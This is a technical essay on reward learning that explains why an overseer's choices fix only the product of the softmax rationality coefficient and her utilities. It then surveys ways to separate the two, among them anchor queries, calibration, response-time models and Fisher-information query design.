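Softmax rules out indifference as an explanation for any overseer who chooses some options more often than others, because an indifferent overseer would choose uniformly. This is progress over Theorem 1, under which indifference fits any behaviour. But the degenerate pairs remain possible in the model's limiting cases.

An overseer who picks A, B and C a third of the time each may value them equally, which would produce these choices at any λ. But λ = 0 would also produce them, whatever her utilities are. The assistant cannot tell from these choices whether she has no preference or badly wants A but is clicking at random because she is bored.

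If λ may be negative, the anti-rational explanation also becomes possible again. Changing the sign of both λ and every utility leaves their product unchanged, so (−U, −λ) fits the choices exactly as well as (U, λ). An overseer who picks A 73% of the time may prefer A, or may prefer B and usually choose wrongly. Pitis's derivation of softmax gives a positive λ only because he assumes that better actions are more likely to be chosen.

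If some overseers are hostile or have misread the instructions, negative coefficients let the assistant reverse their answers instead of discarding them. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, built a method that learns one shared reward and a signed coefficient for each overseer. They tested it on simulated overseers whose true coefficients were 1 (reliable), 0 (random) or −1 (adversarial), with 200 runs for each mixture. When the learned reward started at zero, the method learned the correct reward in every run with three reliable overseers and one adversarial one, and the reversed reward in every run with one reliable overseer and three adversarial ones.

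With ten overseers, the method found the correct sign about 99% of the time when the reliable ones outnumbered the adversarial ones, and did about as well as chance when the numbers were equal. But when the learned reward started at large random values, the mixture of three reliable overseers and one adversarial one gave the correct sign in only 36% of runs. The data fit both signs equally well, so the method works by assuming that most overseers are reliable. An assistant with a single overseer has no majority to rely on and must assume the sign itself.

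The greedy explanation also has a softmax version. If every option in a query has some chance of being picked, setting each option's utility to the logarithm of its choice probability and λ to 1 reproduces the probabilities exactly, since exp(log P(i)) = P(i). For example, if the overseer picks three drafts 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, their utilities are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any policy that takes every action with positive probability is the softmax policy for some reward function.

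If the overseer follows softmax, this construction recovers her true utilities up to level and scale. But if she repeatedly makes the same mistake, such as picking the short report because she doesn't notice that it leaves out a caveat, the construction treats the mistake as a preference for short reports. The data can contradict softmax only when the same options appear in several queries, because softmax then requires their log-odds to agree.

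The modeller decides whether two options count as the same, such as a thorough report in the morning and one in the evening. Suppose the overseer picks the thorough report over the short one 73% of the time in the morning and 55% in the evening. Two explanations fit these choices equally well. She may care less about thoroughness late in the day, in which case λ stays at 1 and the utility gap between the reports falls from 1 to 0.2. Or she may care just as much but be tired, in which case the gap stays at 1 and λ falls from 1 to 0.2.

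Both "λ is positive" and "λ is constant" are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because each separates explanations that predict the same choices. The data can sometimes refute a constant λ, for instance if the log-odds of A over C turn out to be 5 instead of 3, but cannot confirm it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if λ may differ from one comparison to the next, any utilities that rank the options correctly can reproduce the choice probabilities. The assistant can then no longer infer the ratio of 1 to 2, only the order of the options, which is all it could learn from a perfect maximiser.

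### When the scale matters

Armstrong and Mindermann call rescaling a reward function "unproblematic" because it does not change the order of the overseer's preferences. This is right for many decisions, because multiplying all utilities by a positive k multiplies the expected utility of every option, gamble and long-term plan by k, which leaves the best one unchanged. Skalse and Abate similarly prove that an assistant that fits a softmax policy with the wrong λ still ranks all policies correctly, even if the true λ depends on what the overseer wants. They also prove that a wrong λ is the only error in the softmax model with this guarantee.

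The guarantee covers decisions that depend on U alone. Suppose we measure utility in hours of the overseer's time and compare two explanations for why she picks A over B 73% of the time.

| Question | Gap of 1 hour, λ = 1 | Gap of 0.1 hours, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Which draft should the assistant deliver? | A | A |
| How often will she pick B if asked again? | 27% | 27% |
| How much do her mistakes cost per answer, on average? | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
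| How often would she reject a draft that saves her an hour? | 27% | 0.005% |
| Is A worth half an hour of her time in extra work? | Yes | No |

The second row shows that the assistant can predict errors on familiar queries without knowing λ, since those errors depend only on the product λU. It needs λ when it learns an option's value another way, such as by timing how long she takes to use a draft, and wants to predict how reliably she would recognise that value. Errors can be quite sensitive to λ. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of an overseer who labels a pair correctly 90% of the time. Halving λ reduces this to 75%, because the odds of a correct label fall to their square root, from 9:1 to 3:1. In that paper's simulations, a method for repairing faulty rewards coped with a rise in temperature from 1 to 1.1 but did worse when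 the temperature doubled.

The scale also matters when the assistant serves several overseers with different preferences. Suppose one favours the thorough report with log-odds of 2 and another favours the short one with log-odds of 1. If λ is 1 for both, the thorough report gives the higher total utility. If λ is 4 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the utility gaps are 0.5 and 2, and the short report does. Treating everyone's λ as equal gives extra weight to people who answer consistently, whether or not they care more. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility.

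Pooling is easier if the overseers want the same thing and differ only in reliability. If one favours A over B with log-odds of 2 and the other with log-odds of 0.5, the first must have four times the λ of the second. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the answers determine the rewards and coefficients up to a constant added to every reward and a common scale factor, which may be negative. This requires that the comparisons link all the options and that the overseers are linked through shared comparisons in which one option is better than the other. It also requires the assumption that the overseers want the same thing, because the same log-odds fit two equally reliable overseers, one of whom cares four times as much about getting A rather than B.

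Combining different kinds of feedback from one overseer raises a similar problem. Suppose she favours A over B with log-odds of 1 when she clicks on drafts, and C over B with log-odds of 2 when she writes reports herself. If λ is the same for both activities, C is the best. If she is more careful when writing, with λ equal to 5 for writing and 1 for clicks, then C's utility exceeds B's by only 0.4 while A's exceeds it by 1, so A is the best. In this example, a wrong assumption about λ changes which report the assistant should deliver, not just the value it assigns to that report. Collecting both kinds of feedback on the same pair would reveal the ratio of the two values of λ, provided that her utilities are the same in both activities.

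Finally, the scale matters when the assistant weighs the overseer's objective against something measured in other units, as in the last row of the table. Reinforcement learning from human feedback involves this kind of trade-off. Training rewards the language model for high scores but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their output probabilities. Pitis shows that the scale of the learned reward and the coefficient on the penalty matter only through their ratio, so developers need to tune only one of them. He concludes that claims about the "right" temperature are meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the reward. Developers can set the ratio by trying several values and examining the resulting models, but comparisons between responses do not determine it.

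### Potential shaping in sequential decisions

When the overseer's choices affect later choices, there is a second ambiguity, even if the assistant knows λ. Her log-odds depend on long-run values, which combine the immediate reward with the discounted value of whatever follows, so the assistant can tell that she values an action but not whether she values it for itself or for what it leads to.

Suppose the overseer can write a short report today, worth 6, or collect data today and write a thorough report tomorrow. She discounts by a factor of γ = 0.9 per day. Perhaps collecting data is worth 0 to her and the thorough report is worth 10, so collecting has a long-run value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Or perhaps collecting data is itself worth 9 to her and the thorough report is worth 0. Under both explanations she compares 9 with 6, so at any given λ she chooses each option with the same probability.

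The general formula for such changes is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows when she takes action a in state s, E is the average over possible next states, and Φ, the *potential*, assigns any number to each state. In the example, Φ is −10 in the state where she has the data and 0 elsewhere. Collecting data gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, and writing the thorough report loses 10.

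Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof that this change, called *potential shaping*, never affects a softmax policy. Shaping adds the same amount, Φ(s), to the long-run value of every action in state s, so the log-odds between those actions stay the same. Along any sequence of states, the adjustments cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so every policy's total reward also changes by the same amount.

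Econometricians studied this problem under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that potential shaping is the only ambiguity in their model. If the observer knows the environment, the discount factor and λ, two reward functions over states and actions produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. (If rewards may also depend on what happens after an action, the observer cannot tell how they are divided among the possible outcomes, only their average.)

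They also showed how to remove the ambiguity by declaring the reward of one *anchor action* in each state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, whose cost the researcher supplies. With λ = 1, the recovery has three steps:

1. The log-odds between each action and the anchor give the difference in their long-run values.
2. The value V(s) of being in a state satisfies V(s) = r(s, anchor) + γ E[V(s′)] − log P(anchor), where s′ is the state that follows the anchor action. There is one such equation for each state, and together they have exactly one solution.
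3. Subtracting the discounted value of what follows from an action's long-run value leaves its immediate reward.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. *Identification and Anchors*, in the documentation for the econirl software package, calls it an assumption that choices cannot prove and that can lead to wrong predictions. Both are right, but about different uses. Any anchor can fit the overseer's present behaviour, but if the researcher correctly sets the short report to 6 and sets the thorough report to 0 for convenience, the overseer will appear to enjoy collecting data.

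This error matters when circumstances change. Suppose a faulty server now destroys the data half the time, leaving her with no report. If she wants the thorough report, collecting data is worth only 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, and the assistant should write the short one. If she enjoys collecting, it is still worth 9, and the assistant should carry on. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight change in the discount factor can make some reward that fitted the original behaviour lead to the wrong policy. But this is a worst-case result, and for very small changes it relies on enormous potentials, so an assistant that expects rewards of moderate size would run less risk.

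Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that observing behavior in a sufficiently different second environment, or under a second discount factor, can remove the shaping ambiguity. In the example, the assistant could watch what she does after the server fails, provided she knows about the fault.

It could also ask her about single steps, such as whether she would rather collect data and then stop, or do nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove that softmax comparisons of all possible fragments of behaviour, including single steps, leave no ambiguity from reward shaping when λ is known. This assumes that she judges a fragment only by the reward within it. If she also values collecting data for the report it makes possible, her answer will make it look as if she enjoys collecting data.

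None of this determines the scale of the rewards. Shaping adds to rewards in a way that depends on the environment, so changing the environment can reveal it. Rescaling multiplies all rewards by the same number k, and (kr, λ/k) gives the same choice probabilities as (r, λ) in every environment and at every discount factor. Anchor actions do not remove this ambiguity either. In the data example, if the short report is anchored at 6 and the thorough one at 0, log-odds of 3 for collecting data imply a reward for collecting of 9 when λ is 1 and 12 when λ is 0.5.

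## Outside information that fixes the coefficient

The overseer's choices determine only the product of λ and her utility differences. To separate the two, the assistant needs a fact that does not come from the choices and that would be false if every utility were k times larger. Researchers have tried three kinds of fact, and each depends on an assumption that the assistant cannot confirm from the choices.

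| What the assistant adds | What it gets | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed length for the vector of reward weights | λ in units of that length | That the length is right, if the unit is to mean anything |
| Queries with known utility differences | λ in a usable unit, such as hours | That the differences are right, and that λ is the same on other queries |
| Response times | Both λ and the utility differences | How noisy her deliberation is |

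### Fixing the length of the reward vector

Virk and colleagues call their method Blind Inverse Game Theory, "blind" because it does not start from a known λ. They study two-player zero-sum games in which each player responds to the other by softmax. The payoff of each pair of actions is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights θ. The same equations describe an overseer who values reports for features such as thoroughness and brevity, except that she has no opponent.

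Taking the log-odds of each action against a reference action turns the softmax formula into a set of linear equations, which Virk and colleagues write as

Xθ = τy,

where τ = 1/λ, y lists the log-odds, and X records how each action differs from the reference action in each feature, averaged over the opponent's choices. Doubling both θ and τ leaves the equation true, which is the scale ambiguity again. To remove it, Virk and colleagues assume that the length of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) equals a known constant C, which they usually set to 1.

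They prove that θ and τ are then unique if and only if two conditions hold:

- X has full column rank, which means that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. If every extra page also adds one unit of thoroughness, no set of choices can show which of the two the overseer likes.
- y is not zero, which means that the players do not choose uniformly at random.

The estimation has four steps:

1. Count how often the players choose each action.
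2. Build X and y from those frequencies.
3. Find the ratio θ/τ by ordinary least squares.
4. Divide C by the length of that ratio to get τ, then multiply the ratio by τ to get θ.

Suppose the overseer's ratios from step 3 are 3 for thoroughness and 4 for brevity, which form a vector of length 5. Setting C = 1 gives τ = 0.2, λ = 5 and weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Setting C = 10 predicts the same choices, but with τ = 2, λ = 0.5 and weights of 6 and 8.

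Virk and colleagues prove that the errors in θ and τ shrink in proportion to N^(−1/2), where N is the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as much data. In their simulated games, the exponents were −0.49 and −0.48.

They also compared their method with an older one that needs τ as an input. With 10,000 observations and a true τ of 2, the error in θ was 0.12 for their method and 0.14 for the older method with the correct τ. When they gave the older method a τ of 1 or 4, its error rose to 0.50 and 1.04 respectively. They describe their method's performance as near-perfect without prior knowledge of τ. This is true, but they gave their method the length of θ, which they had set to 1 in the simulation. The older method's large errors are almost entirely errors of scale, since halving a vector of length 1 moves it by 0.5 and doubling it moves it by 1.

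They also tested the method with wrong values of the constant, setting the true length to 5 and τ to 2 and assuming lengths from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The method recovered the direction of θ, meaning the relative importance of the features, equally well throughout. Its estimate of τ was off by the same factor as the assumed length, so assuming a length of 1 would give a τ of about 0.4.

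The length of θ is therefore a convention, and the resulting value of λ is not a fact about the overseer. It also depends on how the assistant measures the features. If the assistant records a report's size in words instead of pages, the weight on that feature shrinks, the length of θ changes, and the same choices yield a different λ. If the assistant sets the length of θ to 1 for two different overseers, it assumes that they care equally about their reports.

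### Anchor queries

An *anchor query* is one whose utility difference the assistant knows, or fixes by convention, before asking. Since log-odds equal λ times the utility difference, the assistant can divide:

λ = log-odds / known utility difference.

Suppose the assistant measures utility in hours of the overseer's time. It offers her two forms that achieve the same thing, but one takes half an hour longer to fill in. She picks the quicker form 82% of the time, so the log-odds are 1.5 and λ is 1.5/0.5 = 3 per hour. The assistant can now use λ to interpret her other choices. If she picks draft A over draft B 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, so A is worth 1/3 of an hour (20 minutes) more to her than B, and producing A instead of B is not worth an extra half hour of her time.

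Anchor queries also show whether λ is negative or zero, which ordinary choices leave open. If she picked the slower form 82% of the time, λ would be −3, and the assistant should infer from her other answers that she values more the option she picks less often. If she picked each form half the time, λ would be zero, and an even split between A and B would not be evidence that she values them equally.

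This calculation assumes that half an hour is the only difference between the forms that she cares about. Suppose the longer form is also so tedious that avoiding it is worth a full hour to her. Then λ is 1.5, A is worth 40 minutes more than B, and the extra work is worthwhile after all. No number of further answers to the same query would reveal the mistake. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the corresponding assumption about anchor actions "far from innocuous".

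Two anchors give a partial check. If half an hour produces log-odds of 1.5, a full hour should produce log-odds of 3, and she should pick the quicker form 95% of the time. If she picks it only 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2, so either λ is not constant or the second half hour is worth less to her than the first. But if the assistant has undervalued both differences by the same factor, the two estimates of λ will agree and both be wrong.

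### Calibrating each kind of feedback

An assistant can also create a known utility difference by assigning people a reward function. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* for three kinds of feedback about a robot moving around a grid of coloured cells: demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, and stopping the robot partway. In a calibration phase, the person receives a reward function, such as points for each colour, and gives feedback as if it were their own. The robot picks the λ that makes this feedback most probable, then uses that λ to infer an unknown reward from new feedback.

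In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues used five pieces of feedback on each of four calibration rewards, then five on the unknown reward. When the simulated people followed softmax, the fitted λ worked about as well as the true one. A default of λ = 1 did much worse when people were noisier than that value implies.

Overestimating λ did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the overseer makes a mistake that costs her one unit of utility. Under her true utilities, this mistake has a probability of 27% if λ is 1 but only 0.005% if λ is 10. A robot that assumes λ = 10 will therefore almost rule out her true utilities after one such mistake. A robot that assumes too low a value learns more slowly but is less likely to rule them out by error. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side. They also prove that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting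 ones whatever λ the robot assumes.

This advice is less safe when the robot also decides which kind of feedback to request. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were very reliable at comparisons (λ = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (λ = 0.1). A robot that assumed λ = 1 for both underrated the comparisons and so requested the wrong kind of feedback. Even when λ was the same for every kind of feedback, the best kind to request depended on how high λ was. Demonstrations were more informative at high λ, because the person picks from every possible route. At low λ, a well-chosen comparison was more informative, because most of the routes a person might pick reveal little about the reward.

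The researchers then tested seven people, who gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned rewards. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. For each reward, the researchers fitted λ to feedback from the other four. Fitting helped with demonstrations but made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose between the two kinds of feedback. The sample is small, but the result supports using a separate λ for each kind.

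Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one can "incept" a reward function into somebody's head, which may be difficult outside settings such as driving simulators. Even if people understand the assigned reward perfectly, the scale ambiguity can return, because calibration measures λ per point. If a person cares less about pretend points than about her own reports, her choices will follow the points more loosely than they follow her real preferences, and the calibration data can't be used to convert between the two scales. Ghosal and colleagues also mention fitting λ without an assigned reward, by averaging over possible rewards, but the scale of λ would then come from the assistant's prior beliefs about how large rewards are.

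### Using a known reward to learn more than λ

If the assistant knows the reward for some tasks, it can try to learn the overseer's whole planner from them instead of a single coefficient. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A softmax model can represent random error but not a consistent tendency to underestimate how long work takes. An algorithm that assumed the wrong bias, such as overvaluing short-term rewards, might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

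Shah and colleagues represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They trained it on simulated agents with known rewards, then froze the network and searched for the rewards that best explained the agents' behaviour on new maps. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by assuming the rewards are known for some tasks and that the agent plans in the same way across similar tasks.

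Learning the planner led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network was an imperfect planner, and its inaccuracy hurt more than its flexibility helped. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better. Known rewards can therefore solve the identification problem in principle and still leave a hard learning problem. Better networks might reduce the loss, since it came from the approximation and not from the approach.

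In professional tennis, the reward is known without anyone having to assign it. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied whether players serve to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. They set the reward to 1 for winning a service game (the series of points in which one player serves) and 0 for losing it. This gives a softmax coefficient a concrete unit, because it measures how strongly choices respond to a change in the probability of winning.

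With the reward fixed, Anderson and colleagues could infer what each server *believed* about the chance that a serve in each direction would land in and win the point. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this study to illustrate how a known reward makes beliefs identifiable. Anderson and colleagues also had to restrict the form that beliefs could take, because the reward alone was not enough.

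They found that elite servers choose badly mainly because their beliefs are wrong. Given those beliefs, their choices are close to optimal. They also estimated that Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by changing where he serves, if Djokovic did not adapt.

Even in tennis, the reward is less certain than it looks. Anderson and colleagues compared three versions of the server's objective: winning the game, winning the current point, and winning with the current serve. For most players, winning the current point fitted best. Models in which players try to win the game implied that they were far too pessimistic about their own serves. Players may well want to win the game and use the current point as a shortcut, since under some conditions the two goals lead to the same serves. But an observer who took the objective from the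 rules of tennis would have inferred the wrong beliefs, and an assistant that writes reports has no such rules to start from.

### Response times

People usually decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem about equally good. The *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists use to explain both choices and decision times, expresses this pattern as a second equation.

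In this model, the overseer compares A and B by accumulating evidence. After t minutes, her evidence in favour of A is

E(t) = ut + σB(t),

where u is the utility difference, B(t) is Brownian motion (a continuous random walk with mean zero and variance t), and σ is the size of the noise. She picks A when the evidence reaches a barrier at a, and B when it reaches −a. A high barrier means that she waits for more evidence before deciding.

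Let c be 1 if she picks A and −1 if she picks B, and let T be her decision time. The noise averages to zero, so the average evidence at the moment of decision is u times the mean of T. But her evidence at that moment is exactly a or −a, so its average is also a times the mean of c. Setting these equal gives

u/a = mean(c) / mean(T).

Her choice probabilities give the other equation. When σ = 1, the log-odds of A over B equal 2au, so she follows the softmax rule with λ = 2a. Multiplying half the log-odds (au) by the ratio above (u/a) gives u², which then determines a.

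Suppose she picks A 73% of the time, so that the log-odds are 1 and the mean of c is 0.46.

| Mean decision time | Utility difference u | Barrier a | λ = 2a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.48 | 1.04 | 2.1 |
| 4 minutes | 0.24 | 2.08 | 4.2 |

An overseer who reaches the same choice rate in a quarter of the time has twice the preference and half the λ.

The calculation depends on setting σ to 1. For general σ, the log-odds are 2au/σ² and λ is 2a/σ². If we multiply u, a and σ all by k, every evidence path is stretched by k and reaches its barrier at the same moment as before. The choices and decision times stay the same, while the utility difference becomes ku and λ becomes λ/k, so the scale ambiguity remains. Using response times replaces an assumption about the size of her utilities with an assumption about the size of the noise in her decision process, which now sets the unit of utility.

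The exchange can still be worthwhile, because the noise may be steadier than her preferences or her patience. Take the earlier case in which she picks the thorough report 73% of the time in the morning and 55% in the evening, and suppose that her morning decisions take four minutes on average. The model predicts a different evening decision time for each possible cause of the change:

| What changes in the evening | Mean decision time | True utility gap | Gap inferred with σ = 1 |
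|---|---|---|---|
| She cares a fifth as much | 4.3 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| She settles for less evidence | 10 seconds | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Her evidence becomes noisier | 52 seconds | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The assistant gets the right answer if the overseer cares less or is in a hurry. But if fatigue makes her evidence noisier, the assistant wrongly concludes that she cares less than half as much as she did in the morning.

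Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used the ratio of mean choice to mean time to find a person's favourite option quickly. They point out that times help most on easy queries. With a barrier of 1, an overseer picks the better option 99.3% of the time if the utility gap is 2.5 and 99.995% of the time if it is 5. The assistant would expect less than one mistake in 100 answers in either case. But the overseer's mean decision time would be 24 seconds for the smaller gap and 12 seconds for the larger, and that difference is easy to detect. On hard queries, times can be less useful than choices.

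Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to three datasets that other researchers had collected, which recorded the choices and response times of 42, 31 and 39 people choosing between foods. They then simulated those people answering new queries within a fixed time budget. In all three datasets, using response times as well as choices reduced the chance of picking the wrong favourite. Because the simulated people were built to follow the model, these results support the estimation method but do not test whether real people deliberate this way.

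The assistant needs only the ratio u/a to find a favourite. To get λ, it also needs the formula for u², and an estimator based on that formula performed less consistently in Li and colleagues' simulations. Reading time is also a bigger problem for λ than for rankings. Li and colleagues found that ignoring the time people spend taking in the options barely affected their results. But if the overseer spends three of her four minutes reading, an assistant that counts all four as deliberation will put λ at 4.2 when it is really 2.1. Breaks cause a similar error, and Li and colleagues warn that response times are reliable only if participants stay focused.

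Later work extends the method but still relies on an assumption about noise. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applies to a wider class of decision models, many of which share the ratio of expected choice to expected time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses response times to train reward models, again with the noise set to one, and assumes that everyone has the same reward function. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each labeller their own utilities, and therefore their own drift. Comparing the strength of two people's preferences in this way would require their noise to be equal, which is a stronger assumption than that one person's noise is steady.

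*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model that sees only a few of a new person's choices cannot always adapt to that person's reward, and that adding response times removes this limitation. But it fixes the barriers at ±1/2 and the noise at 1, which makes λ equal to 1 for everyone. The response times therefore help estimate the reward, but λ is assumed rather than estimated. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times more cautiously, as a signal of preference strength.

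### From anchors to the queries that matter

The assistant is meant to apply the λ estimated from anchor queries to queries with unknown utility differences, which are often harder for the overseer too.

Softmax already allows for queries that are hard because the options are nearly equal in value. The difficulty comes from queries where the gap in value is large but hard to see, such as a choice between two long reports, one of which contains a subtle error. There is little reason to expect the λ from choosing between forms to apply there. In the drift-diffusion model, λ = 2a/σ² would fall if unfamiliar material made the overseer's evidence noisier, and would rise if she took more care because more was at stake.

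Suppose the assistant measures λ = 3 on the forms, but her true λ for technical reports is 0.6. If she picks report A over report B 73% of the time, the assistant infers a gap of 20 minutes when the true gap is 100 minutes. With only a few answers, it will be overconfident instead. If it initially thinks A is equally likely to be an hour better or an hour worse, a single answer in favour of A should make it 65% sure that A is better, but with λ = 3 it would be 95% sure.

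Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks. They find it reasonable for variations of one task, but expect people's biases to differ between tasks because people rely on specialised rules of thumb. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, even changing the reward function could change the best-fitting λ. It stayed nearly the same for short-sighted people but varied a good deal for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and for them calibration brought no improvement over the default. The assistant would therefore need to know what kind of mistakes the overseer makes before it could trust a λ measured elsewhere.

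One response is to make the anchors resemble the real queries. The assistant could take a technical report, delete an important caveat, and ask the overseer to choose between the two versions. The assistant would learn how often she notices the omission, but not λ. If she picks the complete version 90% of the time, the log-odds are 2.2, and the assistant still has to know how much she values the caveat to calculate λ. Realistic queries in which one option is certainly better are fairly easy to construct, but ones in which the size of the difference is known are much harder. The assistant might estimate the size afterwards by recording how many hours people lose when they rely on the version without the caveat.

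A more promising approach is to put the known difference inside the hard query. After asking her to choose between A and B, the assistant asks again but adds a half-hour saving to B, perhaps by offering to do a chore for her. If her λ for these reports is 3, the saving lowers the log-odds of A by 1.5, and she will pick A only 38% of the time. If λ is 0.6, the log-odds fall by only 0.3, and she will still pick A 67% of the time. The assistant can therefore measure λ on the hard query itself, without knowing which report is better. Economists similarly include a price among the features of each option in a survey, then use people's sensitivity to price to estimate the money value of the other features.

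The assistant must still assume that she values half an hour as much when choosing between two difficult reports as she does elsewhere. If she ignores the offer because she is concentrating on the reports, her choices will not change, and the assistant will conclude that λ is close to zero and that the gap between the reports is very large.

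## What Fisher-information query design can and cannot do

Every anchor query takes some of the overseer's time, so the assistant has to decide how many to ask and how large to make the known difference. It also has to choose its ordinary queries carefully, since some comparisons reveal much more than others. It can make both decisions using *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the likelihood of the answers changes with an unknown parameter. The assistant can calculate this before asking anything, given a guess at the parameters. The calculation also yields a short proof that no selection of ordinary queries can separate λ from the overseer's utilities.

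### The information in one answer

Suppose again that the overseer's utility for a report is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights w. A query offers two reports, A and B, whose features differ by x. If A has two more units of thoroughness and one less of brevity, then x = (2, −1). The utility gap is w·x, each weight times the corresponding difference, added up. The overseer picks A with probability

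p = σ(λ w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Let y be 1 if she picks A and 0 if she picks B. The log-likelihood of her answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the log-odds is y − p. The log-odds, λ w·x, change at rate λx with w and at rate w·x with λ. By the chain rule, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to (w, λ), which statisticians call the *score*, is

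s = (y − p)(λx, w·x).

The Fisher information is the average of the score multiplied by its own transpose. Since (y − p)² averages p(1 − p), this gives

I = p(1 − p) g gᵀ, where g = (λx, w·x).

Fisher information adds across independent answers. The inverse of the total is a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator (the Cramér–Rao bound), and with plenty of data the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate comes close to this bound.

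If the assistant already knows λ, only the part of the Fisher information for w remains, λ²p(1 − p)xxᵀ. For a given x, the factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so a comparison is most useful when the overseer finds the options nearly even. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares an obvious query to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

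### Why no selection of queries fixes λ

Now multiply the score by the vector (w, −λ):

(y − p)(λ w·x − λ w·x) = 0.

The result is zero for every x and for both answers, so each query's information matrix gives zero when multiplied by (w, −λ). The same is true of any sum of these matrices. The sum is therefore singular (it has no inverse), and the Cramér–Rao bound puts no finite limit on the uncertainty about λ.

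A small step along (w, −λ) raises every weight by some percentage and lowers λ by the same percentage, which is the local form of the scale ambiguity. With one feature and w = λ = 1, all four entries of the information matrix are 0.197 for a query with x = 1 and 0.420 for a query with x = 2. The two matrices sum to one with 0.617 in every entry, so the determinant is still zero. More queries would increase the entries but keep them equal.

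The same cancellation occurs for longer menus, whose scores are sums of such terms, and for queries chosen based on earlier answers. Better design can improve estimates only of quantities that do not change along the direction (w, −λ), such as the product λw and the ratio of one weight to another.

### How large an anchor should be

For an anchor query, the assistant knows the utility difference d, so p = σ(λd) does not depend on the weights. The score is (y − p)(0, d), and its inner product with (w, −λ) is −λd(y − p), which is nonzero when d and λ are nonzero. So if the ordinary queries determine λw, a single anchor query removes the singularity.

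How much it reveals depends on its size. The information about λ is d²p(1 − p). The assistant mostly cares about percentage errors in λ, so the natural quantity is the information about log λ, which is

t²p(1 − p), where t = λd.

| t = λd | She picks the better option | Information about log λ | Standard error after 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.34 | 0.17 |
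| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 0.34 |

A standard error of 0.15 means that the estimate of λ is typically within about 15% of the truth. Small anchors reveal little about λ because she chooses almost evenly whatever its value, and large ones reveal little because she is almost always right. Information peaks at t ≈ 2.4, where she makes about one mistake in twelve. If λ is 3 per hour, as with the two forms in the earlier example, the best anchor is one where the correct choice saves her 48 minutes. The half-hour difference in that example has t = 1.5 and is nearly as good.

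The last row makes large anchors look better than they are. At t = 6, she has a 78% chance of making no mistakes in 100 answers, in which case the maximum-likelihood estimate of λ is infinite. Estimates from large anchors are also more sensitive to slips that have nothing to do with utility. If she clicks at random 2% of the time, the assistant will underestimate λ by about 4% with anchors at t = 2.4 and by 27% at t = 6.

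Preference and reliability therefore call for different questions. A query on which she is exactly indifferent is excellent for learning how she trades thoroughness against brevity. As an anchor it is worthless, because two options known to be equally good produce an even split at every λ. (To learn the overall length of λw, as opposed to the relative weights, the assistant should again look for choice rates near 92%, since the same formula applies.)

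Adding the known difference to a real query, such as a half-hour saving on one of two technical reports, measures λ on the queries that matter, with some loss of precision. Suppose λ is 3 and the log-odds of A over B are 1 without the saving. If she answers 50 times without the saving and 50 times with it on B, the standard error of log λ is about 0.29, against 0.17 for 100 answers about the forms. If the saving is on A for 50 answers and on B for the other 50, the standard error is 0.20, which is only modestly worse than with the forms.

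### Dividing the questions between utility and reliability

To express the gap between A and B in hours, the assistant divides the log-odds by λ, so it needs both numbers. Their relative variances add. If the log-odds are 1, each ordinary query contributes 0.197 to the information about the logarithm of the log-odds, and each well-chosen anchor contributes 0.44 about log λ. With n ordinary queries and m anchors, the relative variance of the gap is about

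1/(0.197n) + 1/(0.44m).

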